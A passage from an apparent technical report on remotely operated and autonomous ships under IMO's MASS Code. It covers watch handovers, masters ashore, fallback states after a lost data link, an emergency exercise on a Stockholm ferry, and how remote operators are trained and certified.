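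Under paragraph II/13.4.3, the master should be able to take control in an emergency. On a crewed ship whose watch is ashore, this could cause the same confusion as in the earlier example, because an operator ashore does not see the master walk in as an officer on the bridge would. If the master starts steering without telling the operator, the arbiter blocks the operator's commands, but the operator still has the watch under the STCW principle. The bridge display could prompt the master to confirm taking the watch as well as the controls. Until the master responds, the operator should keep watching the traffic and report it by voice.

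If a master ashore has three ships and one is in trouble, another master has to take command of the other two. The handover takes time because, under the Code, that person should establish situational awareness first. The owner could keep a second master briefed on all three ships during each shift.

### What the relief needs to know

AMSA's text requires the officer taking over a watch, called the relief, to be personally satisfied about a list of matters and not simply accept the outgoing officer's word. The table lists the main items alongside what a ROC would reasonably add.

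| Subject | On a conventional bridge | Added in a ROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's movement | Position, course, speed and draught | Age of the data, and a check against an independent source |
| Surroundings | Weather, tides, visibility, nearby ships and expected hazards | What the cameras and radar cannot currently show |
| Equipment | Condition of navigation equipment and compass errors | State of the data link, and where on the route it will weaken |
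| Automation | How to manoeuvre with the engines on bridge control | Mode of each function, who supervises it and its response deadline |
| Limits | Master's standing orders | Active limits, and how close the ship is to them |
| Unfinished matters | Hazards that may arise during the watch | Open alerts, what the operator has tried and what other ships have agreed by radio |
| Other ships | None, as the officer has only one ship | Every ship on the desk, and which will need attention first |

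STCW's engineering rules are in some ways a better model for a ROC than its bridge rules. According to *Excerpts from the 2010 STCW Code*, a relieving engineer must already find out the mode of operation of the main systems, which equipment people are running by hand, what work is under way on the machinery and who is doing it. A remote operator who can start machinery from shore needs this information too.

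A long briefing can be out of date by the time it ends. If an operator hands over three ships and briefs for four minutes on each, the first briefing is eight minutes old when the third ends, and at 10 knots the first ship has moved 1.3 nautical miles in that time. It would be better to transfer responsibility for each ship as soon as its briefing ends, with a display that shows which operator has which ship.

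The outgoing officer must not hand over to someone who seems unable to do the job, and must tell the master. If a manoeuvre to avoid a hazard is under way, the handover must wait until it is complete. Relieving officers must also wait until their eyes have adjusted to the dark. An operator ashore, by contrast, needs time to understand the traffic, and could show that they do by saying where the nearest ships will be in five minutes.

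In a ROC, the relief should also refuse a ship if:

- nobody can say which mode a function is in
- an open alert has no explanation
- the position disagrees with an independent source
- the link is too poor for the control the ship may need
- accepting the ship would exceed the number that the master plan allows.

Refusal of a handover should apply to a single ship, not to the whole desk. If each ship is manoeuvring 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of three is manoeuvring 27% of the time. An operator who had to wait until all three were quiet would often finish late and soon be tempted to ignore the rule. The ROC also needs someone who can keep control of a refused ship when the outgoing operator reaches their working-hours limit.

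### Do structured handovers work?

Leaving an item out of a handover can be fatal. On 6 July 1988, the night shift on the *Piper Alpha* oil platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The leak and the fires that followed killed 167 people. The public inquiry found that the information had not reached the night shift at the handover.

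It is harder to show that a checklist prevents such failures. In 2004 Emily Patterson and colleagues described 21 strategies they had observed in shift changes at NASA's mission control, nuclear power stations and dispatch centres, but they did not measure whether the strategies reduced errors. The best evidence on outcomes comes from hospitals. In 2014 Amy Starmer and colleagues reported on 10,740 admissions at nine children's hospitals, before and after doctors adopted a structured handover that ends with the incoming doctor repeating the main points. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, and handovers took no longer.

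The hospital study had no separate comparison group, the doctors received training along with the checklist, and errors fell clearly at only six of the nine hospitals. The results are still a good reason to try the method in a ROC. However, a checklist does not stop officers from passing on false information. The relieving officers on the *Royal Majesty* accepted the ship's wrong position at every change of watch, and a form listing the GPS reading would not have helped them. The independent check in the table is therefore probably worth more than any other addition.

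### The dispute over a master ashore

In *MASS*, an article written for the Nautical Institute's magazine while IMO was still drafting the Code, Captain Aly Elsayed argues that any ship carrying people should carry a master and crew. No two emergencies are alike and help may be far away at sea, so someone competent has to be on board. Elsayed also thinks people are careful when their own lives are at risk. Masters refuse to leave port in bad weather partly because they would be on the ship. A ship that can accommodate passengers or technicians already has room for a master, and data links remain unreliable.

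The argument about self-preservation is weaker than the one about emergencies. Elsayed does not compare accident rates and accepts that the subject needs research. The crews of the *Royal Majesty* and the *Manawanui* had every reason to protect themselves, but this did not help because they misunderstood what was happening. Fear for one's own life is more likely to matter when the danger is obvious, as when deciding whether to sail into a storm. A master ashore does not face that risk and may find it easier to give in to commercial pressure. The Code addresses this through the owner's safety management system, which should preserve the master's overriding authority wherever the master is.

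For ships with people on board, the Code largely matches Elsayed's position. It is slightly stricter, because he would let flag and coastal states exempt ships near the coast, or in oil fields and wind farms, where rescuers are close by. Paragraph II/14.2.1.12 contains no such exemption, although a flag state could depart from it because the Code is not binding.

The governments in the joint working group had been less certain. They agreed that a master need not always be on board but must have the means to intervene, and that a master can delegate tasks but not overriding responsibility. One delegation thought that the existing rules on this responsibility implied that the master was on board. Others suggested that if the link failed, someone on board with a master's qualifications could take over the master's tasks until it returned. IMO's report also includes the view that qualifications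 alone would not be enough to decide who could step in. Keeping the master with the people on board avoids this problem. In May 2026 the Maritime Safety Committee also decided that the Code needed no separate provisions on delegation for now, so each owner has to write down which tasks a master may pass to an operator.

Crewless ships remain difficult. The legal scholar Gustavo Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, argues that the main danger is a "capability gap", in which there is always a responsible master, but that person may lack the information, time, authority or means to do the job. For example, the law of the sea expects masters to help people in danger, but a master ashore cannot do this unless the ship has equipment that can pick people up without a crew. Da Luz is writing about responsibility for operating the ship, not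 legal liability after an accident, which the Code does not settle.

One reply is that masters have never been able to act at every moment. A sleeping master is still responsible for what happens on the bridge, and meets that responsibility beforehand by giving standing orders and choosing officers. A master ashore could likewise approve the voyage plan and decide in advance what the ship should do if the link fails. This reply is fair only if the master can in practice change the plan or refuse to sail. Even then, the comparison is incomplete, because an officer can wake a sleeping master, but a master ashore who has lost the link can do nothing until it returns.

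The Code addresses much of what da Luz asks for. It calls for ample time, an immediate override and records detailed enough for investigators to reconstruct what happened. Owners should keep these records for at least 30 days. Trials could show whether these provisions give a master ashore real command. Da Luz suggests that the experience-building phase include command transfers between ROCs, poor links and overrides under time pressure, and that it collect near misses and failed interventions as well as uneventful voyages. A useful trial would interrupt the link halfway through a command transfer and then ask each master separately who was in command.

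## What the ship does when nobody takes control

A master ashore cannot steer the ship if the link is lost, and an operator with a working link may be too busy or too badly informed to try. In either case, the ship has to keep itself safe until someone takes control. Paragraphs II/8.3 to II/8.5 of IMO's Code provide for this with a sequence of states, from normal operation to a contingency plan.

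### From a degraded state to a contingency plan

Suppose a small container ship with no crew is crossing a wide bay. It has a satellite link and a mobile link to the ROC, and its operational envelope requires at least one of them to work.

- Normal operation: both links work, and the ship follows its planned route.
- Degraded state: the satellite terminal fails, but the mobile link carries all the necessary data, so the ship is still within its envelope.
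- Fallback state: the mobile link fails too. The ship is now outside its envelope, so it goes to a waiting area clear of traffic and holds its position there.
- Contingency plan: the thrusters fail, and the ship starts drifting towards the shore. It drops its anchor, and the ROC, which can follow it on coastal radar, sends for a tug.

IMO defines normal operation as any operation within the envelope, so a degraded state still counts as normal. The Code does not limit how long a ship may stay in a degraded state. The container ship could sail for days with a broken satellite terminal, and one more failure would then cut off contact. An owner could prevent this by adding a time limit to the envelope, for example by requiring the ship to head for port if the terminal is not repaired within 12 hours.

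A fallback state should protect people, other ships, infrastructure and the environment, and should not itself create an intolerable risk. Depending on the risk assessment, a ship may need more than one independent fallback state at any time. Holding position and sailing slowly to a harbour are not independent, because a power failure would prevent both. Anchoring is a better second option if the anchor's release has its own power supply. The MASS Record lists the conditions for entering each state and any order in which the ship should try them.

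### Why stopping is not always safe

A stopped ship still drifts with the wind and current, and it may be in the way of other vessels. The table lists five common responses, judged by ordinary seamanship. Passing control to a second station is, strictly speaking, an alternative to a fallback state, because it may keep the ship within its operating envelope.

| Response | Narrow channel | Heavy weather offshore | Dense traffic |
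|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Gains time, but the rudder has less effect | Eases the motion, but the ship needs enough speed to keep its bow to the waves | Gains time, but ships behind must overtake |
| Hold position | May block the channel | Wind and waves may overpower the thrusters | Other ships must go round |
| Anchor | Keeps the ship off the bank if it has room to swing, but may block the channel | Water usually too deep | Reasonable outside the traffic lanes, if shallow enough |
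| Follow a safe route | Often best, if steering and sensors work | Often best, either into the waves or towards shelter | Only as safe as the automatic collision avoidance |
| Pass control to a second station | Too slow unless the operator there is already following the ship | Good, if that station has a separate link | Good, if the operator has time to understand the traffic |

In a narrow channel, a ship that stops 100 metres from the bank in a one-knot cross-current will run aground in just over three minutes. In heavy weather, a ship without power usually turns side-on to the waves and rolls, which can shift its cargo. In dense traffic, other ships may expect a stationary MASS to give way and realise too late that it will not.

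Staying put also does not move the ship away from a nearby danger. Christensen and colleagues simulated a minute of movement at one knot in ten harbour scenes with a fire. A vessel that held its position gained no distance from the fire. On average, one that kept its course ended up 4.3 metres closer, while one that followed the path chosen by the AI model ended up 3.5 metres farther away. The gain from the model's path was small, and in one scene the vessel following it ended up slightly closer to the fire.

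Continuing under automatic control can also fail. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical crewless ship that loses its link just as the remote operator is about to avoid a collision. The ship switches to autonomous operation, but rain and salt have affected its cameras. It does not follow the collision regulations, and people on the other vessel die. A ship should therefore keep checking that its fallback options would work.

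*Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for road vehicles, which is to keep them out of places where they could not stop acceptably, even if they can drive there. Otherwise, a remote operator may have to choose between leaving a stopped vehicle in an unacceptable position and moving it at an unacceptable risk. Under the same rule, a channel with no safe fallback state would be outside the envelope unless the ship had a crew on board or a tug escort.

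### How long a ship can hold its position

*Testing of RBAT on Specific Cases of MASS Concepts* (DNV for EMSA, 2022) examines a lost link on a hypothetical 80-metre cargo ship. The crewless, battery-powered ship crosses the 5.7 nautical miles of the Oslofjord between Horten and Moss in about 35 minutes. If it loses contact, it informs the vessel traffic service and warns other ships with light signals and through the automatic identification system (AIS), which broadcasts its position. It then uses its thrusters to hold position until the link returns.

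This is reasonable for a short interruption in calm water, but the ship cannot wait indefinitely. Its batteries hold enough power for a return trip plus a margin. If the ship has not recharged at the far end and loses the link halfway back, it has enough power left for about 17 minutes of cruising, plus the margin. The water is up to 200 metres deep along the route, so anchoring may not be possible. A busy car ferry uses the same route.

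EMSA's report lists three safe harbours near the route, with good anchoring in 8 to 40 metres of water. The ship could hold its position for a few minutes and then head for one of them while it still has power. Unlike waiting in place, this would require automation that can navigate to the harbour without supervision.

### Losing and regaining the link

A link can be too slow for steering by hand but still good enough for supervision, so each mode of operation needs its own delay threshold. If the delay grows, the ship might first reject direct rudder orders and accept only changes to its heading or route. If the operator was steering when all contact stopped, the grant of control would expire within seconds. If the automation was steering, the ship has lost only its supervisor and can wait longer before entering a fallback state.

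The wait (W) and the time needed to reach the fallback state (F) must together be shorter than the response deadline (TDL):

W + F < TDL.

If the automation can keep the ship safe for 15 minutes and the waiting area is ten minutes away, the ship can wait almost five minutes for an operator to take control before it has to leave. If the area is 20 minutes away, the ship couldn't reach it in time even if it left at once, so the owner needs a closer area or a different fallback state.

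A very short wait causes needless fallbacks. Suppose the link drops out ten times a day for an average of 20 seconds, and the lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which short dropouts are much more common than long ones. The expected number of fallbacks per day is 10 × e^(−W/20), where W is the wait in seconds. A ten-second wait gives about six fallbacks a day, a one-minute wait gives one every two days, and a two-minute wait gives one every 40 days. Real links have rare outages far longer than this model predicts, so the owner still has to plan for them.

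The table shows a longer outage on a coastal passage, with invented times. The automation is steering, and the ship has no crew.

| Time | On the ship | At the ROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 min | The link slows down. The ship stops sending video but keeps sending radar tracks and alerts | "Link poor. Video off" |
| 1 min | Contact stops. The ship follows its route and tries its other links | "No contact", with the age of the last data |
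| 3 min | The wait ends. The ship slows down, warns nearby ships and heads for the waiting area | "Ship should now be heading for waiting area" |
| 15 min | The ship holds its position | The operator checks its position with the vessel traffic service |
| 40 min | The link returns. The ship reports what it has done | "Contact restored. Ship has control" |
| 42 min | The link has been steady for two minutes | The operator reviews the situation and requests control |

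Under paragraph II/8.4.5 of the Code, a ship should be able to notify its remote operators when it enters a fallback state. A ship without a link cannot do this, so the ROC has to work out from the approved fallback plan what the ship should be doing. The display should make clear that this is a prediction. A fire or collision could also have ended contact, so the operator needs an independent report of the ship's position.

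The two-minute delay at the end keeps the ship from switching in and out of its fallback state when the link is unstable. Control should not return to the ROC automatically, because the operator's picture is 40 minutes old. The operator should first find out what has changed, then accept control through the usual transfer procedure.

### What the link must withstand

Under section III/17.2 of the Code, the owner should set connectivity requirements for each voyage phase and mode of operation, allowing for the weather. The owner should monitor the link against these requirements and have measures ready, including a fallback state, in case it does not meet them. The Code sets no maximum delay or outage length. Instead, the ROC's certificate record states the performance the flag state has accepted.

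If both of a ship's satellite terminals use the same network, a single network failure can cut the link. In August 2025, a worldwide outage of the Starlink satellite network interrupted a US Navy test and left two dozen uncrewed vessels "bobbing off the California coast" for almost an hour, according to Business Recorder's *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*. That many vessels drifting in a busy strait would have seriously endangered other ships.

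A network can also fail because too many vessels need it at once. A Reuters story carried by Marine Link reports that Starlink struggled during Navy tests in April 2025 because controlling several boats and aerial drones took so much data. EMSA's report estimates that a ship may need more bandwidth while entering a fallback state. If fog sends a whole fleet into fallback states at the same time, the ships could overload a link that is normally adequate.

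When a ROC is under attack, its link to the ship may still work perfectly, so waiting for the link to fail would not protect the ship. Paragraph II/12.4.3 calls for early detection of the breach and a separate way to cut off the ROC's communications and control. The ship should then enter a fallback state until it can connect securely to a safe ROC, unless another control station, possibly on board, can take over. The compromised ROC should reconnect only after someone has verified that it is secure. The cut-off also needs protection, because an attacker who could trigger it could stop a whole fleet.

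### Four emergencies on one ferry

Costa, Bram and colleagues (2026), in *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries*, staged several emergencies in a row on *Estelle*, a small automated ferry that crosses a canal in Stockholm. All but one of the researchers work for the Swedish research institute RISE; the other works for Torghatten, which operates the ferry. *Estelle* carries up to 24 passengers and normally has one operator on board. For the exercise, that post was empty, and a single operator acted as master from a makeshift ROC. This was the ferry's own bridge with its windows covered, so the operator had to rely on cameras, a chart with laser-scanner data and the thruster controls. Three firefighters acted as the rescue service, and three researchers played passengers.

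First, a dummy in a life vest fell overboard. A passenger threw a lifebuoy, and the operator raised the alarm and held the ferry near the dummy until the fire brigade recovered it. A simulated battery fire then filled the passenger deck with smoke, and the operator guided the passengers onto a rescue boat. After the fire was out, the operator lost control of the ferry, which drifted towards an object. The operator anchored it remotely, and the firefighters towed it and tried to bring it to the dock.

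Communication generally worked well at first, but the operator had to follow the ferry, the radio, the rescue services and the passengers at the same time. The operator described this as "too many external links". The firefighters were also handling several conversations and could take in only limited detail on the way. They needed to know how many passengers were on board, which is hard to confirm without a passenger list. The ferry looks much the same at both ends, so instructions mentioning the bow or port side could be ambiguous.

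The crew's knowledge of the ship was the hardest thing to replace. Firefighters normally ask the crew for guidance, and they doubted that all their colleagues would feel comfortable using an unfamiliar touchscreen, even with instructions. To board, they had to jump onto a ledge and open a gate. Everyone treated the operator as the master throughout, but responsibility for the passengers moved to the firefighters as the passengers boarded the rescue boat. It remained unclear where rescuing people ended and salvaging the ferry began.

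The firefighters estimated that a rescue boat would take about 15 minutes to arrive, or up to 45 if crews were busy. A fallback state therefore has to last at least that long, but a person in the water needs help sooner. Participants wanted the ferry to have clearly marked physical controls for urgent actions, such as a lever to release the anchor, protected against misuse by passengers. They also suggested recorded messages for passengers, so the operator would have fewer conversations to handle.

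The exercise was easier than a real emergency. It took place on a warm day with light wind and little traffic, and everyone knew the scenario. The operator could feel the ferry move, which an operator in a ROC ashore could not. Costa and colleagues also assumed that the operator could start the fire-extinguishing system remotely, although the real ferry does not allow this. The anchoring command still worked after the operator had lost control of the ferry, so the exercise did not test a complete loss of the link. The exercise gives better evidence about how people cooperate than about whether the ferry could protect itself.

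### How far a ROC counts as a safety measure

In EMSA's report, a safeguard counts as a separate layer of protection only if it can still work after the original failure and regardless of what any other layer does. By this test, a ROC's value depends on the hazard. If the navigation system misreads its camera images, an operator who sees only the same images adds little protection. The cargo ship in the report therefore has extra sensors for the operator, and the ROC also receives data from coastal radar. If the link to the ship fails, the operator can no longer use the extra sensors on board. The ROC can still use the coastal radar to warn other ships, but it cannot steer its own.

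A ROC could still count as a safety measure despite the concerns from the University of York's Boundaries of Autonomy (BOAUT) trials, but having an operator on duty is not enough to justify this. The owner should have to show, for each hazard, that the operator can notice the problem, understand it and still reach the ship in time.

When the link is down, the ship's own fallback state has to be the safeguard. Under paragraph II/8.4.2, the fallback response should be testable. A flag state could ask for a sea trial in which someone disconnects every link, without warning the ROC, at the point on the route where stopping would be most dangerous. A crew would be on board, ready to step in.

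## Training and certifying remote operators

Much of what a ship's officer knows is just as useful in a ROC. The collision regulations, voyage planning, radio procedure and the effects of wind and tide do not change when the person steering moves ashore. An officer who has kept watches in busy waters also has a good idea of what a ferry or a fishing boat is likely to do next.

The new skills mostly concern the equipment between the operator and the ship. The UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's guidance notice *MGN 703* (2024) lists topics for training in remote operations. Operators learn how weather affects the data link, which data to keep when its capacity falls, how to change to another link and how to tell when a sensor is failing. They also learn to allow for delay when plotting the ship's position. If the data arrive two seconds late, a ship making 10 knots is about 10 metres ahead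 of where the screen shows it. An error of that size matters far more beside a quay than in the open ocean.

Remote operators lose cues that officers on board use without thinking, such as the roll of the deck, a change in the engine's vibration or the direction of a fog signal. Sensors can replace some of these cues. The MCA's topics include inertial sensors, which measure the ship's motion, and systems that pick up sound signals. Operators should also be able to explain how keeping a look-out through cameras affects their depth perception, and how displays affect their judgement of the ship's motion. Experienced officers may need this part of the course most, because they learned to judge distance by looking out of a window.

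Deciding when to overrule the automation is harder to teach from a list of topics. Officers are familiar with autopilots, but an ordinary autopilot does not suggest a course to avoid another ship.

### Training under the MASS Code

Under paragraph II/14.4.2 of IMO's Code, remote operators should:

- hold qualifications at a level no lower than STCW requires
- show that they can do the work at their level of responsibility
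- complete additional training in remote operations, including an evaluation
- understand the systems of the ROC and the ship well enough to operate them safely
- become familiar with each new ship, its ROC and their own duties there
- take part, as appropriate, in the training and drills for that ship.

Crew members on board need extra training too, based on the task allocation summary. If the ship uses a ROC, they should practise emergencies and system failures together with the remote operators. Operators who take over responsibilities from the crew should also join the ship's security drills.

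Joint drills are worth the effort because people ashore and on board can each do their own part correctly and still misunderstand each other. For example, separate drills would probably not have revealed the ambiguous directions on the Stockholm ferry. A demanding drill for the small container ship might start with a fire alarm while the operator has the watch, and then cut the link before the operator has told the crew where the nearest ships are.

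The Code does not specify a syllabus, a number of hours or a pass mark. IMO's sub-committee on training had noted in 2025 that detailed training requirements would have to wait until the technical ones were final, according to DNV's *IMO Sub-committee on human element, training and watchkeeping (HTW11)*. For now, each flag state has to decide how much additional training is enough.

### The UK's pilot framework

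MCA's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Pilot Framework* (2025), published on 30 June, is a detailed, voluntary UK scheme for small vessels. Training providers can use it to design courses and submit them for approval. MCA's *Introduction to the Remote Operator Pilot Framework* (2025) lists the working group's members, including vessel operators such as Ocean Infinity and Fugro, the seafarers' union Nautilus, and several colleges and universities. MCA plans to review the framework every year.

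The MCA's *Remote Operator Roles and Functions Descriptor* (2025) divides remote navigators into operational and management levels. An operational-level operator may take charge of a navigational watch, but only a management-level operator may be the master. The descriptor does not yet include roles for engineers, even though Massterly's trial of one operator for three ships involves an engineer's job.

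MCA compares the remote operator's new certificate of proficiency with the one for dynamic positioning, in which a computer uses thrusters to hold a ship in place. Both certificates supplement a certificate of competency, the main licence to work as an officer or master.

Candidates need a certificate of competency before they start. Under the MCA's *Remote Operator Certification Framework* (2025), this can be a workboat certificate, an STCW officer's certificate or a deck officer's certificate for fishing vessels. Someone from the fishing industry can therefore qualify without having served on a merchant ship. To qualify at the management level, they must first convert their certificate to a master's certificate for small commercial vessels.

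| Phase | What the candidate does | Minimum time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Operational course | 40 contact hours | Operational certificate; may keep a watch |
| II | Watches in a ROC and a book of set tasks | 120 hours over at least 15 days | References from the company and the master |
| III | Management course | 40 contact hours | Management certificate; may be master |

Before keeping a watch, the operator also needs training in the company's procedures, the ROC and the vessel. Candidates have five years to complete all three phases. The 120 hours of watches amount to only 15 eight-hour shifts. A candidate could easily finish them without seeing a serious automation error, so the simulator has to provide that experience.

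The pilot covers uncrewed vessels under 24 metres long and under 500 gross tonnage, so it excludes most of the ships to which the MASS Code applies. The operator's certificate of competency limits the size of vessel they may work with, as it would at sea; the certificate of proficiency adds no size limit of its own.

The operational competences, in MCA's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework*, fall into 11 groups, from monitoring safety to responding to emergencies. For each item, a table gives the knowledge or skill, the permitted methods of assessment and the criteria for passing. Candidates must, for example:

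- "give and take control of the vessel between control positions" without losing control of its systems
- explain their "responsibility to intervene" in automated functions, and recognise when they need to
- recognise unreliable sensor information, and not act on "scanty information", a phrase from the collision regulations.

For all three, a provider may use one or more of an approved training programme, simulator training, practical training or an examination. Under the table alone, a candidate could pass the item on giving and taking control with a written answer. MCA's *Remote Operator Training Descriptor* (2025) makes this less likely, because the method has to suit the competence and MCA reviews the provider's plans before approving a course.

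The item on intervening is more worrying because a candidate who can explain on paper when to intervene may still misjudge it on the screen, as several deck officers did in the Norwegian simulator trial.

Training at the operational level is also weak on manual override. Candidates learn to use emergency stops and to put the vessel into a safe state (the UK's term for a fallback state), but they only have to explain what an override does and when to use it. The MCA treats acting when automation has exceeded safe limits as a separate competence and places it at management level. It belongs at both levels, because an operator on watch may have to act before the master reaches the control position. The navigation competences are also written for a single vessel, so someone who will supervise three needs further training.

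MGN 703, which covers uncrewed vessels certified under the UK's Workboat Code, still applies during the pilot. Operators of these vessels need the same certificates as the crew of an ordinary workboat. They must also complete training in remote operations, radio, cyber security and the company's own systems before keeping a watch. The pilot gives owners a standard way to provide the general part of this training, but UK operators do not yet need the new certificate.

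Glasgow Maritime Academy's *USV Remote Operator ROC Training by The World Yacht* already advertises a 40-hour operational course, the minimum length, for up to eight people at £9,500 each. Instructors need a remote operator's certificate and 400 hours of remote watches. Taken literally, this rule would prevent the scheme from starting, because only an approved course can issue the certificate. The MCA will presumably have to accept other evidence from the first instructors.

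### The longer courses proposed for larger ships

EMSA commissioned a study (CMOROC) of the competences that remote operators of larger ships would need. The resulting report, *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres* (Jung, Harre and colleagues, 2023), covers a small container feeder, a ferry on a one-hour crossing and a bulk carrier on long voyages. The researchers held interviews and workshops and observed work on various ships. They then described each task that would move to a remote operation centre, with the information and resources it would need, and grouped the tasks into jobs. They derived the competences and two training programmes from these jobs.

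EMSA's *Competence Tables*, an appendix to the study, sets minimum requirements for operators of remotely controlled ships at least 30 metres long. It covers navigators and engineers at operational and management level, and system administrators at operational level. The clearest gap in STCW is the lack of a system administrator role. The nearest existing job is the electro-technical officer, who looks after electrical and electronic equipment on one ship, whereas a ROC's network may connect many ships.

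Jung and colleagues concluded that STCW qualifications are "fully necessary", with very few exceptions, for anyone who monitors a MASS and intervenes in its control. They also found these qualifications insufficient on their own. They propose a 15-week basic programme, which requires a watch officer's certificate for entry, and a further 15-week advanced programme for senior navigators and engineers. In-service training would add 15 weeks to the basic programme and eight to the advanced one.

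At 40 hours a week, the basic course would take 600 hours, 15 times the UK minimum. Some of the difference is reasonable, since a bulk carrier is far more complicated than a 12-metre survey boat and the UK figure leaves out company training. Jung and colleagues present their programmes as proposals and accept that current knowledge may be insufficient for final guidelines. Setting a performance standard and recording how long people take to reach it would be more useful than debating the number of weeks.

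The study's method also makes its conclusion about STCW less surprising. Researchers who start largely from officers' tasks on board and move them ashore will tend to find that operators ashore need an officer's competences. This is good evidence about what operators need to know, but weaker evidence about where they have to learn it.

### Norway, DNV and the revision of STCW

DNV developed an earlier standard for remote operators with Norway's regulator, the Norwegian Maritime Authority, as well as the University of South-Eastern Norway, Kongsberg Maritime and Wilhelmsen, according to The Motorship's *First competence standard and recommended guidelines for remote operators*. Kongsberg Maritime and Wilhelmsen are also behind Massterly's trial, so the standard draws on practical knowledge but reflects the views of likely employers.

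DNV's *Competence of remote control centre operators*, published in August 2021, gives a basic set of competences for monitoring and controlling autonomous, remotely operated and remotely supported vessels. A standards catalogue now lists that edition as inactive. The companion document, *Certification scheme for remote control centre operators*, published the same month, covers training, assessment, retention of competence and equipment. DNV's *Supporting remote control operations in shipping* describes the scheme as guidance for centres that examine operators and issue personal certificates. A certificate can show an employer or a flag state what an operator can do, but it is not a flag-state licence.

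In the UK, the industry's tables also came before the government's. Maritime UK's *MASS Operator Competence Tables* (2023) include a support level, which the MCA's pilot lacks. Such a level may well be useful for ROC staff who help with the look-out or the data link without taking charge of a watch.

IMO has moved slowly. According to its *Autonomous shipping*, its 2019 guidelines for trials called for "appropriately qualified and experienced" people without defining the qualifications. A full review of STCW has been under way since April 2022. Dominguez (2026), in *Sub-Committee on Human Element, Training and Watchkeeping (HTW 12)*, told delegates in February that they had begun the second phase, the revision itself. IMO's *Comprehensive review of the STCW Convention and Code* reports that the session received more than 160 documents on the review. With that much to settle, common rules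 for remote operators are unlikely to come soon.

In the meantime, countries may develop incompatible schemes. In *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, published by IMarEST, a professional body for marine engineers, Liam Talbot warns that the sector could fragment if every company and regulator interprets the Code separately. If certification rules diverged in this way, an operator with a UK certificate might have to qualify again to supervise a ship under another flag. A ROC with ships under four flags could have nobody on the night shift who is legally allowed to take over all of them.

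### Building a simulator course for handovers

Under the MCA's training descriptor, simulator exercises should run in real time and become harder as the course goes on. The simulator must be able to reproduce a poor data link, failures on the ship and in the ROC, and emergencies. Instructors should brief the candidates, record each exercise and hold a full debrief afterwards.

Some emergencies are new even to an experienced master. Under MCA's generic checklist for a fire in the ROC, the operator raises the alarm, informs the master, puts a backup ROC on standby, considers stopping the vessel and checks the traffic around it. If everyone has to leave the building, the operator manoeuvres the vessel out of the way of others, broadcasts a radio warning, puts the vessel into a safe state and starts the transfer to the backup ROC. Candidates have to practise these steps while an alarm is sounding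 and they feel a strong urge to leave.

The guidance does not specifically mention automation that makes a plausible mistake. A course on handovers needs to include such mistakes, as well as cases in which the automation is right and the candidate should not intervene. The scenarios below are one possible sequence.

| Scenario | What the candidate should do | What the instructor records |
|---|---|---|
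| An alert gives five minutes' warning of a crossing ship | Check traffic and depth, then order a turn | Time to understand, time to act and passing distance |
| The automation proposes a sound manoeuvre | Leave it alone | Whether the candidate intervened, and why |
| The automation proposes a turn towards a small boat that only the camera shows | Overrule it | Whether the candidate checked the camera first |
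| The displayed position drifts by half a mile without an alert | Notice from the radar distance to a headland, and take control | Time until the candidate noticed |
| The link slows down, so rudder orders arrive late | Stop steering by hand and set a heading | Whether the candidate noticed the delay before giving an order |
| The link fails during a control transfer | Warn nearby ships and follow the fallback plan | Which station the candidate thinks has control |

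If half the automation's proposals in training exercises are wrong, candidates will learn to distrust all of them. If only one in 100 is wrong, as may be the case with a good system, most candidates will finish the course without encountering an error. One in five might be a reasonable compromise, provided the instructor explains that errors are much rarer at sea.

A candidate can avoid a collision despite performing poorly. In the six-minute encounter described earlier, the ship needs three minutes to turn clear, so the operator has to give the order within the first three. Suppose one candidate gives it after 2 minutes 20 seconds, having found the other ship, the shallow water and a third vessel. Another gives it after 1 minute 10 seconds without seeing the third vessel, which happens to turn away. Both avoid a collision, but the second candidate, though faster, should worry an instructor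 more. The assessment therefore has to cover awareness and timing as well as the result.

A candidate's awareness and response timing are difficult to measure in the same run, because freezing the simulator to ask questions interrupts the response. The instructor could freeze some runs and time others, or replay the recording afterwards and ask what the candidate knew at each point.

One test scenario is also too few to separate competent candidates from weak ones. Suppose a competent candidate notices 80% of silent errors and a weak one notices 50%. With a single scenario, the weak candidate passes half the time. With five scenarios and a pass mark of four, the weak candidate passes only 19% of the time, but the competent one passes only 74% of the time, so some competent candidates will have to repeat the test. More scenarios would separate them better but take longer. If each takes 20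 minutes, including briefing and debrief, ten scenarios for each of eight candidates would take one instructor almost 27 hours of a 40-hour course. Running candidates in parallel and scoring the recordings later would help, but a provider that teaches only the minimum hours will struggle to test handovers properly.

There is some evidence that exposing people to automation errors changes how they work. In an experiment reported in 2008 by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated process plant with a computer aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had not, but the training did not completely remove the risk of relying on it too much. This was a small laboratory experiment, and it did not show how long the benefit would last on a night shift in a ROC.

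The ship experiments described earlier measured how people performed but not how much they had learned from a course. The UK pilot could help to measure this learning. A provider could test candidates on unfamiliar scenarios before the course, at the end of it and again after their 120 hours of watches. If half of the candidates trained only with automation that worked correctly and the other half also encountered automation errors, comparing their results would show whether training with errors is worth the simulator time.

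A short course cannot reproduce a long, quiet watch. A candidate in a simulator knows that something is about to happen, and four uneventful hours would use up a tenth of the course. Unannounced exercises during watches in a real ROC are a better test of how operators respond after a long, quiet period, preferably using a simulated ship shown beside the real ones.

### Do remote operators need to have been to sea?

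To be certified as an officer of the watch on a merchant ship of 500 gross tonnage or more, a candidate normally needs at least 12 months of seagoing service as part of an approved training programme, or 36 months without one. Remote operators would need the same sea time if they had to hold the same certificate.

The Code's phrase "level not less than" STCW's leaves a little room for interpretation. A flag state could accept a course ashore that it judged to reach that level. Germany's draft of March 2025 would have made this harder by requiring remote watchkeepers to be qualified "as if they were seafarers serving on board". The draft listed as co-sponsors the UK, Spain, the Netherlands, the International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations, the Nautical Institute and the International Transport Workers' Federation, which represents unions.

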